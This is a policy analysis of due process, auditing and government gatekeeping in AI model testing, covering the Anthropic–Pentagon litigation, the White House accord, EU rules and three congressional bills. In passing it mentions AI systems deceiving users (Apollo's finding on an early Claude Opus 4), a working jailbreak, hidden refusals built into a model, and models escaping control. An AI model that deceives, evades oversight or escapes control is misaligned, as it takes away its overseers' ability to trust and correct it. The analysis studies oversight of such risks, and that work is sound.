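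On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Henderson, who had written *Ralls*, dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this view, the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or could access an installed model, because Anthropic trains each new version, has strong opinions about what Claude should refuse to do, and might build in a refusal that testers miss. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

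The difference between the statutes explains part of the conflict, since the 2018 law does not require an adversary. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a narrower action than the social-media orders that Lin struck down. But the judges also disagreed about the Constitution. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, whereas Lin had found that the government violated free speech and due process.

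Critics have focused on the wider definition of risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might get them excluded. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. The majority's reading follows the words "any person", but it could cover almost any supplier that argues with the Pentagon about safety.

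On October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law requires. The law lets an agency postpone both for an urgent security need, so the dispute is partly about whether there was one. By November 20 the court had not answered. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

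### From government contracts to testing

The Pentagon's designation excluded Anthropic from government business, but no agency refused to test its models because of it. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards while the lawsuits were under way. A ruling that the government unlawfully blacklisted a supplier does not give any developer a right to have its models tested.

The question of what a company must lose before the government owes it a hearing carries over to AI evaluation. If CAISI never answers Halden's application, Halden has lost no property, legal right or reputation, so *Ralls* and *Hesai* don't help it. If CAISI publishes a report that calls Halden's model dangerous, Halden's reputation suffers, but the company would still need to show the loss of a legal right, or a stigma so severe that it could hardly stay in business. If a law or regulation then barred models with bad reports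 from federal contracts, Halden would be in much the same position as Hesai. It should get the unclassified findings and a chance to reply before the bar took effect.

Halden's right to fair treatment would therefore be weakest at the start of the process, when a gatekeeper decides whether to look at its model.

### Why a voluntary programme may leave nothing to review

A company that wants a court to review an agency's reasoning normally needs a "final agency action", meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A testing programme that issues no approvals or refusals may never take such an action. If OpenAI needed no permission to release GPT-5.6, as the White House insisted, there was no decision for a judge to strike down.

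An agency's silence is even harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that courts can end an agency's unreasonable delay only where the law requires the agency to take a specific step, and no law requires CAISI to test Halden's model. Halden can't challenge the President's requests under the Administrative Procedure Act either, because the Supreme Court has held that the President is not an "agency" under that Act. The order behind the framework gives developers no enforceable rights, and the lawsuit over the secret framework can force the government to release documents but not to test the model.

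In the California case, five agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, had taken steps to stop using Claude, but Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims against them because their records did not show a finished decision. Agencies that had announced a complete break lost on the same claim. An official who quietly stops using a product may therefore be safer in court than one who puts the decision in writing.

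Informal government action can sometimes be challenged. Lin treated Hegseth's post as a final action because he led the department and had ordered compliance "effective immediately", and she thought his use of social media was irrelevant. A developer could also argue that a supposedly voluntary request was a threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York official had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views. That argument needs evidence of a threat, and it works best when the government is punishing speech. Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress about the export bureau's "tools" would help show a threat, but a developer held back for a sincere safety reason would struggle to show that the government was punishing speech.

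If the government acts by export letter instead, as it did in June, courts have a decision to review, but Congress has exempted export controls from arbitrary-and-capricious review. A due-process claim should survive, as it did in *Ralls*. The government would reply that a working jailbreak was too urgent to allow advance notice, which is a stronger argument than the Pentagon's in *Hesai*.

### Hearing a case without exposing the secrets

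Neither *Ralls* nor the Anthropic cases required a court to decide what a company may learn about classified evidence. In the California case, the government filed its entire record on the public docket. In a dispute over the NSA's cyber tests, by contrast, the questions, the logs and perhaps the pass mark would be secret. Courts have three main ways to handle secret evidence.

| Method | What the company learns | Main weakness |
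|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | The substance of the accusation | The government writes it and may leave out what matters |
| Cleared counsel | Nothing directly; its lawyer reads the evidence | The lawyer usually can't ask the client about it |
| Private reading by the judge | Nothing | Nobody in the room argues the company's side |

A summary could tell Halden that its model broke into a defended network without help in four of ten attempts, without describing the network. Halden could then check whether the testers had used the right version of the model. In 2012 the US federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury should have tried either a summary or a lawyer with security clearance before relying on classified evidence against an Oregon charity. It still upheld the designation because it thought the charity would have lost anyway. In American criminal cases,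 judges guard against misleading summaries by comparing them with the original evidence and approving them only if they leave the defendant about as able to mount a defence as the original would.

Cleared lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay read classified evidence in a secure room and may not discuss it with their clients. Britain uses "special advocates", whom the government appoints to represent people in closed hearings. In 2009 its highest court held that suspects under control orders must be told enough of the case against them to instruct their advocates. For AI tests, a cleared engineer might help more than a cleared lawyer. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a small developer would need to borrow an expert who already has clearance.

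**Private reading.** The 2018 procurement law lets the government show classified evidence to the judges alone. This protects secrets best, and a judge can at least spot an empty file or a reason that has nothing to do with security. But a judge reading Michael's memo in private would probably not have known that Anthropic can't alter an installed model, because the people who knew that worked at Anthropic.

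The methods work better together. A testing agency could always provide a summary and bring in a cleared expert if the developer disputes a technical point, and the judge could check that the summary is fair. This would take the government some time, and an expert who has seen the tests is one more person who could leak them.

### Are the courts too deferential and too slow?

A sceptic can point to the outcomes of these cases. Ralls waited nearly two years for a ruling that it was entitled to reply, and never got a judgment on whether it was dangerous. Hesai won but stayed on the list. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, even on an expedited schedule, and then deferred to the Pentagon. A developer could replace its best model in that time. Halden would probably run out of money before it got a ruling.

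Courts can act quickly when the government's conduct looks bad enough. Judge Lin's first order came 17 days after Anthropic sued. It suspended a ban that the company expected to cost it billions of dollars, but did not force the Pentagon to use Claude. Officials had made the case unusually easy for her by announcing their anger on social media. More discreet officials would leave less evidence, giving a judge less reason to doubt their explanation.

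Lawsuits also make the government explain itself, whatever the result. Anthropic saw the Pentagon's reasoning only because it sued, and the most alarming accusation lasted about two weeks after that. The D.C. Circuit defers mainly to predictions about danger. Its decision in *Hesai* shows that it will still enforce notice and a chance to reply, which an official can provide while keeping the final decision on security.

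## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Ralls, Hesai and Anthropic claimed in court a constitutional due process right to notice and a chance to reply, but that right binds only the government, not a private firm that a developer hires to check its safety work. The developer can usually dismiss the firm if it dislikes the findings. If the developer has money and a choice of firms, this removes much of the gatekeeper's power and raises doubt about the value of the test. A small developer may have the opposite problem of too little choice, if only a few firms can do the work and larger clients have already booked them.

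### The September accord and its December deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. This is consistent with Stigler's theory that industries shape their own regulation, although the accord keeps nobody out of the market.

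*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found. The auditor therefore reports to its client's directors, and the accord does not require it to send anything to the government or the public.

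Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. That job seems to have gone to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

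The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. According to Stan, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for their technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work.

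Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. An early start gives the auditor time to learn how the company works, but it also tempts the company to ask the auditor what the standards should be, which would leave the auditor checking its own work. The job has also changed slightly. In September the auditor was to assess whether controls worked, but under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire one "to monitor model safety". Monitoring could mean continuous access to models in training, while an assessment could mean one visit a year.

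Companies face no stated penalty for missing a date, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an external auditor by signing a contract on December 30 for a week's review of a single control. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a broken public promise might give it a case, but Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when listing the agencies that would deal with misuse. Informal pressure is more likely, since the same government also buys software and sends export letters.

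### Nobody has defined an independent auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check that the accord leaves these points undefined. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

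For now, each company judges the independence of its own auditor. The accord's board committee is supposed to help, and it resembles the audit committee that American listed companies must have. But that audit committee is only one part of the system Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its accountants, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Under the Act, independent directors hire the auditor, the auditor may not design the client's financial systems, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. A separate oversight board inspects the audit firms. The accord includes the committee but not these other protections. A committee's independence also depends on who elects its members, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

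Ownership creates another conflict of interest. Scale AI, which wrote the DualChem chemistry test with CAISI, sold a 49% non-voting stake to Meta in 2025. Nothing in the accord would stop Meta or OpenAI from hiring Scale.

### What the client's money does to a test

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the ordinary system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. Independent technicians who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just under the limit.

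For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent technicians to repeat some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't be used to separate their effects. An AI developer's controls are also harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which a technician can measure again in an afternoon. Repeating an audit of whether a company would notice its model misbehaving means seeing the same logs, interviewing the same staff and making a judgement. Because the audit depends on judgement, a friendly auditor has more scope to favour the company. The Gujarat reform therefore probably matters more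 for AI, even though the spot checks would cost more and catch less. It would still be useful to retest the parts that can be repeated, such as whether a safeguard stops a known attack.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It is funded mainly by donations, including about $17 million raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. But it still depends on developers for access to their models and information. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI shared unusually sensitive information and in return required that OpenAI's communications and legal teams approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report and noted that the condition did not apply to its other published reports. There's no sign that OpenAI removed anything important,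 but readers had to take METR's word for that. An evaluator that quarrels with a developer can lose its access, just as a paid auditor can lose a contract.

Evaluators chosen by developers sometimes report unfavourable findings. Apollo Research, a London group that specialises in testing whether models deceive people, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic published that advice when it launched a later version, in which it reported having largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic chose to publish, and a developer that got the same advice under the accord could give it to the board committee without publishing it. Apollo has since started selling tools that monitor AI agents. If a customer then hired Apollo to audit its controls, Apollo might be assessing its own product, a conflict much like those that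 Sarbanes-Oxley forbids for accountants.

### Too few auditors

All of this assumes that a developer can find an auditor. Few organisations have tested unreleased frontier models in depth, and those that have are small. METR, for example, had a few dozen staff in 2025. Large accountancy and security firms have many more people, but their expertise is mostly in checking documents and procedures. Desai makes a similar distinction and thinks neither kind of expert is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

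Suppose three firms can do the work well and each has two teams, which gives them 72 team-months a year. If the six companies that signed the accord each release four major models a year, and a serious audit of each model takes one team three months, those audits use all 72. When Halden calls in March, the next free slot is in January. Halden has to wait because the auditors serve their best clients first, even though nobody has decided to exclude it. Those clients pay more, return every quarter and would notice if a small company got their slot.

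The real numbers could be better or worse, since the accord calls for an audit of controls, not of every model. Developers could also keep the same auditors on retainer all year, and a cautious company might buy time from several. Higher fees would attract new firms, but developers can sign contracts faster than firms can train people to judge a model that can break into networks.

Desai warned that if assurance were too expensive for smaller firms to take part, it would leave gaps across the market. The same problem arose earlier in American accounting, where auditors' checks on internal controls cost small listed companies far more in proportion to their size. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from these checks in 2010. A similar exemption is harder to justify for AI, because a small company can build a dangerous model.

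The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows for the shortage. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. If a company searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without them, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty. This exception keeps a company in Halden's position from being stuck, but it also gives a company that would rather not be tested a reason to search half-heartedly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

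### Europe's notified bodies

The code covers developers of general-purpose models. The EU has relied for decades on private companies called notified bodies, which manufacturers pay to certify that products such as medical devices are safe. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends this system to some "high-risk" AI, such as certain facial-recognition systems. Most other systems on the Act's high-risk list, including those used in hiring and education, need only the developer's own assessment.

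Article 31's independence rules are much stricter than anything in the accord. A notified body must be independent of the developer, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the developer's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not help design or market high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The ban on ties to competitors would probably keep Scale from certifying an OpenAI product as long as Meta owns its stake in Scale.

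A developer may normally choose its notified body, so the body still has a financial incentive to please its clients. But the developer must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. A developer that is refused can still apply elsewhere, though the next assessor will know about the refusal.

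A notified body that refuses certification must give detailed reasons, and Article 44 requires that an appeal procedure against its decisions be available. This is more than any American developer was offered in June 2026. But the article leaves open who hears the appeal, how quickly, and whether a developer can appeal when a notified body has no room for it. The Act also sets no deadline for certification. Notified bodies must consider a company's size and reduce their fees for small ones, which would help Halden pay but would not move it up the queue.

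Europe's regulation of medical devices shows how reducing one of the two dangers can increase the other. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified the manufacturer's quality system for years, on visits it announced beforehand. TÜV maintained that the manufacturer had deceived it, and the case doesn't prove that fees bought leniency, but announced visits make inspectors easy to deceive. The EU then required certifiers like TÜV, known as notified bodies, to qualify again under tougher rules and make unannounced visits.

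The new law applied from May 2021, and the notified bodies that had qualified could not keep up. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Many manufacturers added to the delay by sending incomplete files. In March 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for others, partly because hospitals might otherwise run out of equipment.

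The AI Act's timetable has slipped in the same way. Its main high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

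### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude, and no notified body certifies those models. The Office has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. Those experts must be independent of every AI developer, and the Commission chooses them, so the company can't choose a lenient one.

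Developers get procedural rights in exchange. Suppose Halden trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds safety duties. Halden must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that its model is harmless despite its size. If the Commission designates the model anyway, Halden can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. A demand for access must state its legal basis, purpose and time limit.

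Article 94 adds protections taken from EU product law. Before taking a measure against Halden, the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give Halden at least ten working days to reply. If the danger is too urgent to wait, Halden is heard as soon as possible afterwards, and the Commission must then promptly review the measure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce them.

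This procedure is very different from June's letter to Anthropic. A European official could still have acted within a day, given a working jailbreak and a good enough reason, but would then have owed the company written grounds, a hearing and a route to a judge. The weak point, familiar from American export licensing, is that the Office has no deadline for finishing an evaluation, so it can keep a developer under investigation for as long as it likes. These rights also don't let a developer demand a test. They begin when the Office takes an interest, and Halden might want a clean report for its customers long before that.

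### Approving auditors is a second gate

Most remedies for lenient auditing require a list of eligible auditors. Random assignment needs a pool to draw from, and a ban on conflicted firms needs someone to decide which firms are conflicted. Whoever keeps the list becomes a second gatekeeper, as OSHA is for electrical laboratories. An official who has no power to refuse Halden can still block it by refusing, or failing to answer, the only auditor with capacity to take Halden on. Whoever keeps the list of the verification organisations proposed in Congress will have the same power.

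Two other systems have written rules for this gate, and the accord has none.

| | EU notified bodies | US auditors of listed companies | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A national authority | The oversight board created in 2002 | Each company |
| Published criteria | Article 31 of the AI Act | The Act and the board's rules | None |
| Deadline | None for the authority; two weeks or two months for objections from the Commission or other countries | 45 days from a complete application | None |
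| If nobody replies in time | No objection, so the body may start work | The law requires approval unless the board has refused or asked for more information | Does not arise |
| Challenge to a refusal | Depends on national law | Review by the Securities and Exchange Commission | None |

The American rule comes closest to a complete procedure. An audit firm knows the conditions, gets an answer in about six weeks and can appeal a refusal to a different agency. The board can pause the deadline by asking for more information, so an answer can take longer, as also happens in export licensing. In the European system, the applicant succeeds if nobody objects within a set period, but that period starts only after a national authority has acted, and the authority has no deadline.

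Approval by default is easier to accept for auditors than for models. A dangerous model may do its damage in a week, whereas a poor auditor does harm gradually, and a government can approve it provisionally, recheck some of its work and remove it. Because a poor auditor could still approve several bad models before the government removes it, the rechecking has to start with its first audits, when it has the least to lose.

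Choosing the gatekeeper is harder. The six signatories agreed in September to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If those include qualifications for auditors, the audited companies will be choosing who may audit them. A reasonable-sounding condition, such as previous experience with a frontier model, would reserve the work for firms they had already hired. The White House task force could act as gatekeeper instead, but one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. He may be fair about Anthropic's auditor, but any ordinary recusal rule would keep him out of the decision.

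## Three bills in Congress on testing frontier models

Under the September accord, each company decides whether its auditor is qualified and independent. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give that decision to the Commerce Department and set rules for stopping a dangerous model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. Trahan revised it in November, so some details of the July text may have changed.

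Two other proposals are newer. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff (D) announced the MONITOR Act. As of December 6, none of the three had become law.

### Three sizes of developer

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Its duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years and including any affiliates.

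| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a safety report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it does, and register with the Commerce Department |
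| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

A company must meet both conditions to move up a level. A laboratory that had raised and spent $3 billion without selling anything would therefore not be "large" and would not need an audit. If Halden spent $400 million and trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but it would not need an auditor.

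If Halden's model fell below the threshold, the bill would not apply to it, however dangerous the model was. Section 3(f) lets officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a threshold that can only rise is likely to miss a growing number of dangerous models, and Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

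### What the verifier judges

The verifier is a private, independent organisation that needs a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The bill gives no role to CAISI or the NSA, the government's two main testers.

Verifiers would mostly judge a company's safety arrangements, including its monitoring and its response to detected risks. They would report at least every six months. No provision requires developers to wait for a verifier's result before releasing a model, so a developer could release and replace a model between two reports.

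The bill lets each applicant for a verifier's licence propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether the plan is adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this approach because best practice changes faster than Congress can amend a law. The approach also means that two verifiers could apply different tests to similar companies, and a developer could choose the verifier whose tests suited it.

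They would all apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which section 2(1) defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk fairly exactly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in which the model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes control. It gives no method for measuring the benefits. A verifier who thinks that a model will cure diseases could accept dangers that another would refuse, much as an FCC commissioner could find almost any decent applicant to be in the public interest.

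A verifier must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The July text provides no appeal against a verifier's findings and no direct penalty for ignoring the recommendations, although section 3(c)(4) lets the Under Secretary require some corrections.

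### Rules for the verifiers

Section 3(c) requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence. It must disclose its funding and check its staff for conflicts of interest, and its subcontractors must meet the same conditions. For the yearly compliance audits of large developers, section 4(c) bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payments that depend on the result.

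But the developer still chooses and pays its verifier. To discourage leniency, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This is a stronger deterrent than anything in the accord. However, Section 5(q) weakens the incentive to be strict by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

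The bill has no conflict-of-interest rule for the officials who run the scheme. General federal ethics law would stop a Commerce Secretary from making decisions about a company whose shares the Secretary owned, but it would not cover a stake owned by the government itself, such as the one the administration has discussed with OpenAI.

Finding a verifier could be the hardest part of complying for a growing company. A developer that becomes "very large" may have only 90 days to retain one, and section 5 does not oblige any verifier to take it as a client. If all verifiers are booked, the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a shortage it did not cause. Unlike the European code of practice, the July text makes no exception for a company that can't find one. GAO would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers, which might prompt Congress to act.

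### Emergency orders

Only the Commerce Secretary can block a model, through an emergency order under section 8. An order may restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The bill also lets the Secretary limit a model to particular people or purposes, so officials could still decide which customers get it, as they did in June.

The ground for an order is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which section 2(13) defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a disaster, so a Secretary could argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away. A court might reject that reading because it leaves the word "imminent" with almost no meaning, but the definition allows it.

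The procedure is much better than the one Anthropic faced in June. Suppose Halden's new model can break into hospital networks, and on March 1, 2027 the Secretary serves a provisional order stopping its release.

1. The Secretary must normally warn Halden first and give it a chance to reply and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer Halden the chance promptly afterwards.
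2. The order must describe what makes the model dangerous, what Halden may not do, and what would lead the Secretary to lift the restrictions. If Halden could remove the danger by fixing something, the order must describe the fix.
3. Halden has ten days to ask for a hearing. It asks on March 3, so the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by April 2.
4. At the hearing, Halden may see all the information on which the Secretary relied. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
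5. If Halden loses on April 2, the provisional order lapses on April 9 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which needs a written finding with facts and reasons.
6. A final order made on April 5 lapses on July 4. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The default rule favours the developer. If the Secretary never decides on Halden's request, the provisional order lapses on April 15, 45 days after service, and no final order can follow. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. In export licensing, by contrast, an applicant can wait indefinitely for an answer. The July text leaves one similar gap. If Halden asks the Secretary to lift an order, the Secretary must answer within 14 days, but nothing happens if the answer is late.

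The appeal is a weaker safeguard than the timetable because the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified. The Secretary may pick an official to run the hearing, but the bill does not require that official to be independent. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic would have appealed to Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter.

Halden could then challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The judge would ask whether the order was arbitrary and capricious, a test that Congress has exempted export controls from. But section 8(k) bars almost any court challenge while an order is provisional. A provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. A Secretary could therefore impose one and let it lapse without having to defend it in court.

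An exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. It doesn't clearly cover claims from a company that accepts the law but believes the Secretary is punishing it for criticism, as Anthropic claimed the Pentagon did. American courts usually require very clear wording before concluding that Congress has barred a constitutional claim, so a judge might hear the case anyway.

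Two other provisions would matter if the evidence came from secret tests. The bill gives Halden access to everything the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified material and no arrangement for summaries or cleared experts. The Secretary would have to disclose secrets or, more likely, the two sides would argue in court about what the provision meant. Section 8(b) also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who wanted more freedom could avoid the assessment by not publishing them.

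### Whether the bill would have prevented June

Section 8(l) makes emergency orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

Section 8 looks like a direct answer to the export letter, but whether it applies depends on the reason the government gives. A future Secretary could describe a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 as a risk of technology reaching China, and argue that the section does not apply. Anthropic would have had to show that the government was acting "in whole or in substantial part" because it feared a catastrophe. David Sacks's comment that the jailbreak amounted to a cyber weapon would have helped it show this.

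The clause is also broad enough to cover requests like the one that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, since it applies to any action with the purpose or effect of restricting a model. But declaring a request unenforceable changes little if the company has already agreed to it, and OpenAI had good reasons not to sue the government. The customers kept waiting could not have sued under the clause, because it gives only developers that right.

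### The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals

The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy promises "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Jacobs describes civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". In ordinary English, this wording sets a stricter condition than FRONTIER's "present or impending" risk, though the legal definition will matter more than the announcement's.

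Maloy also argues that developers should show that they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use". If the final text follows this idea, a company might have to prove that its model is safe before releasing it, whereas under FRONTIER the Secretary has to show that the model is dangerous. A duty to prove safety would better protect the public against unexamined models, but would make deadlines and appeals more important, because a slow reviewer could keep a harmless model off the market.

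The two House proposals differ on whether states can add their own rules. FRONTIER's section 9 stops states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including catastrophic-risk audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", which would let states go further. Each state with its own testing rules would be another possible gatekeeper, and a small developer would find several sets of rules harder to manage than Google would. But a state could also keep testing honest if companies gained influence over the federal scheme. ARI, which organised September's coalition letter, criticised the limit on state laws in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations,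 although section 4(g) lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially.

Schiff proposes more continuous testing. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" who would evaluate and report risks, and for a law requiring all companies to have them. According to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the MONITOR Act would regulate the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

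A resident monitor could see a problem during training, months before a visiting auditor would. The main question is who appoints the monitor. A company can pick someone sympathetic, while an official who makes the appointment gains a permanent presence inside a business that may also be a government supplier or critic. Requiring every company to have a monitor would give Halden the outside scrutiny that a customer might want, but it would take a far larger share of Halden's budget than of OpenAI's.

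The table sets the three side by side. A dash means that the answer is not established, not that the proposal omits the point.

| | FRONTIER (July text) | SAFE AI (outline announced in November) | MONITOR (Schiff's statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be tested | Very large developers, by a verifier (§5); large ones, by a compliance auditor (§4(c)) | Frontier developers | All companies, in Schiff's September essay |
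| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers; private auditors | Outside reviewers | Independent monitors inside companies |
| Who can block a model, and why | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk (§8(a)) | The federal government, for "serious and immediate danger" | — |
| Criteria set by public rulemaking | Yes for frameworks and verifiers (§3); no for emergency orders | — | — |
| Review clock and default rule | No clock for tests; provisional orders lapse within 45 days (§8(e)) | — | — |
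| Written reasons | Yes for emergency orders (§8(b), (c)); no provision on refusing a verifier's licence | "Due process" promised | — |
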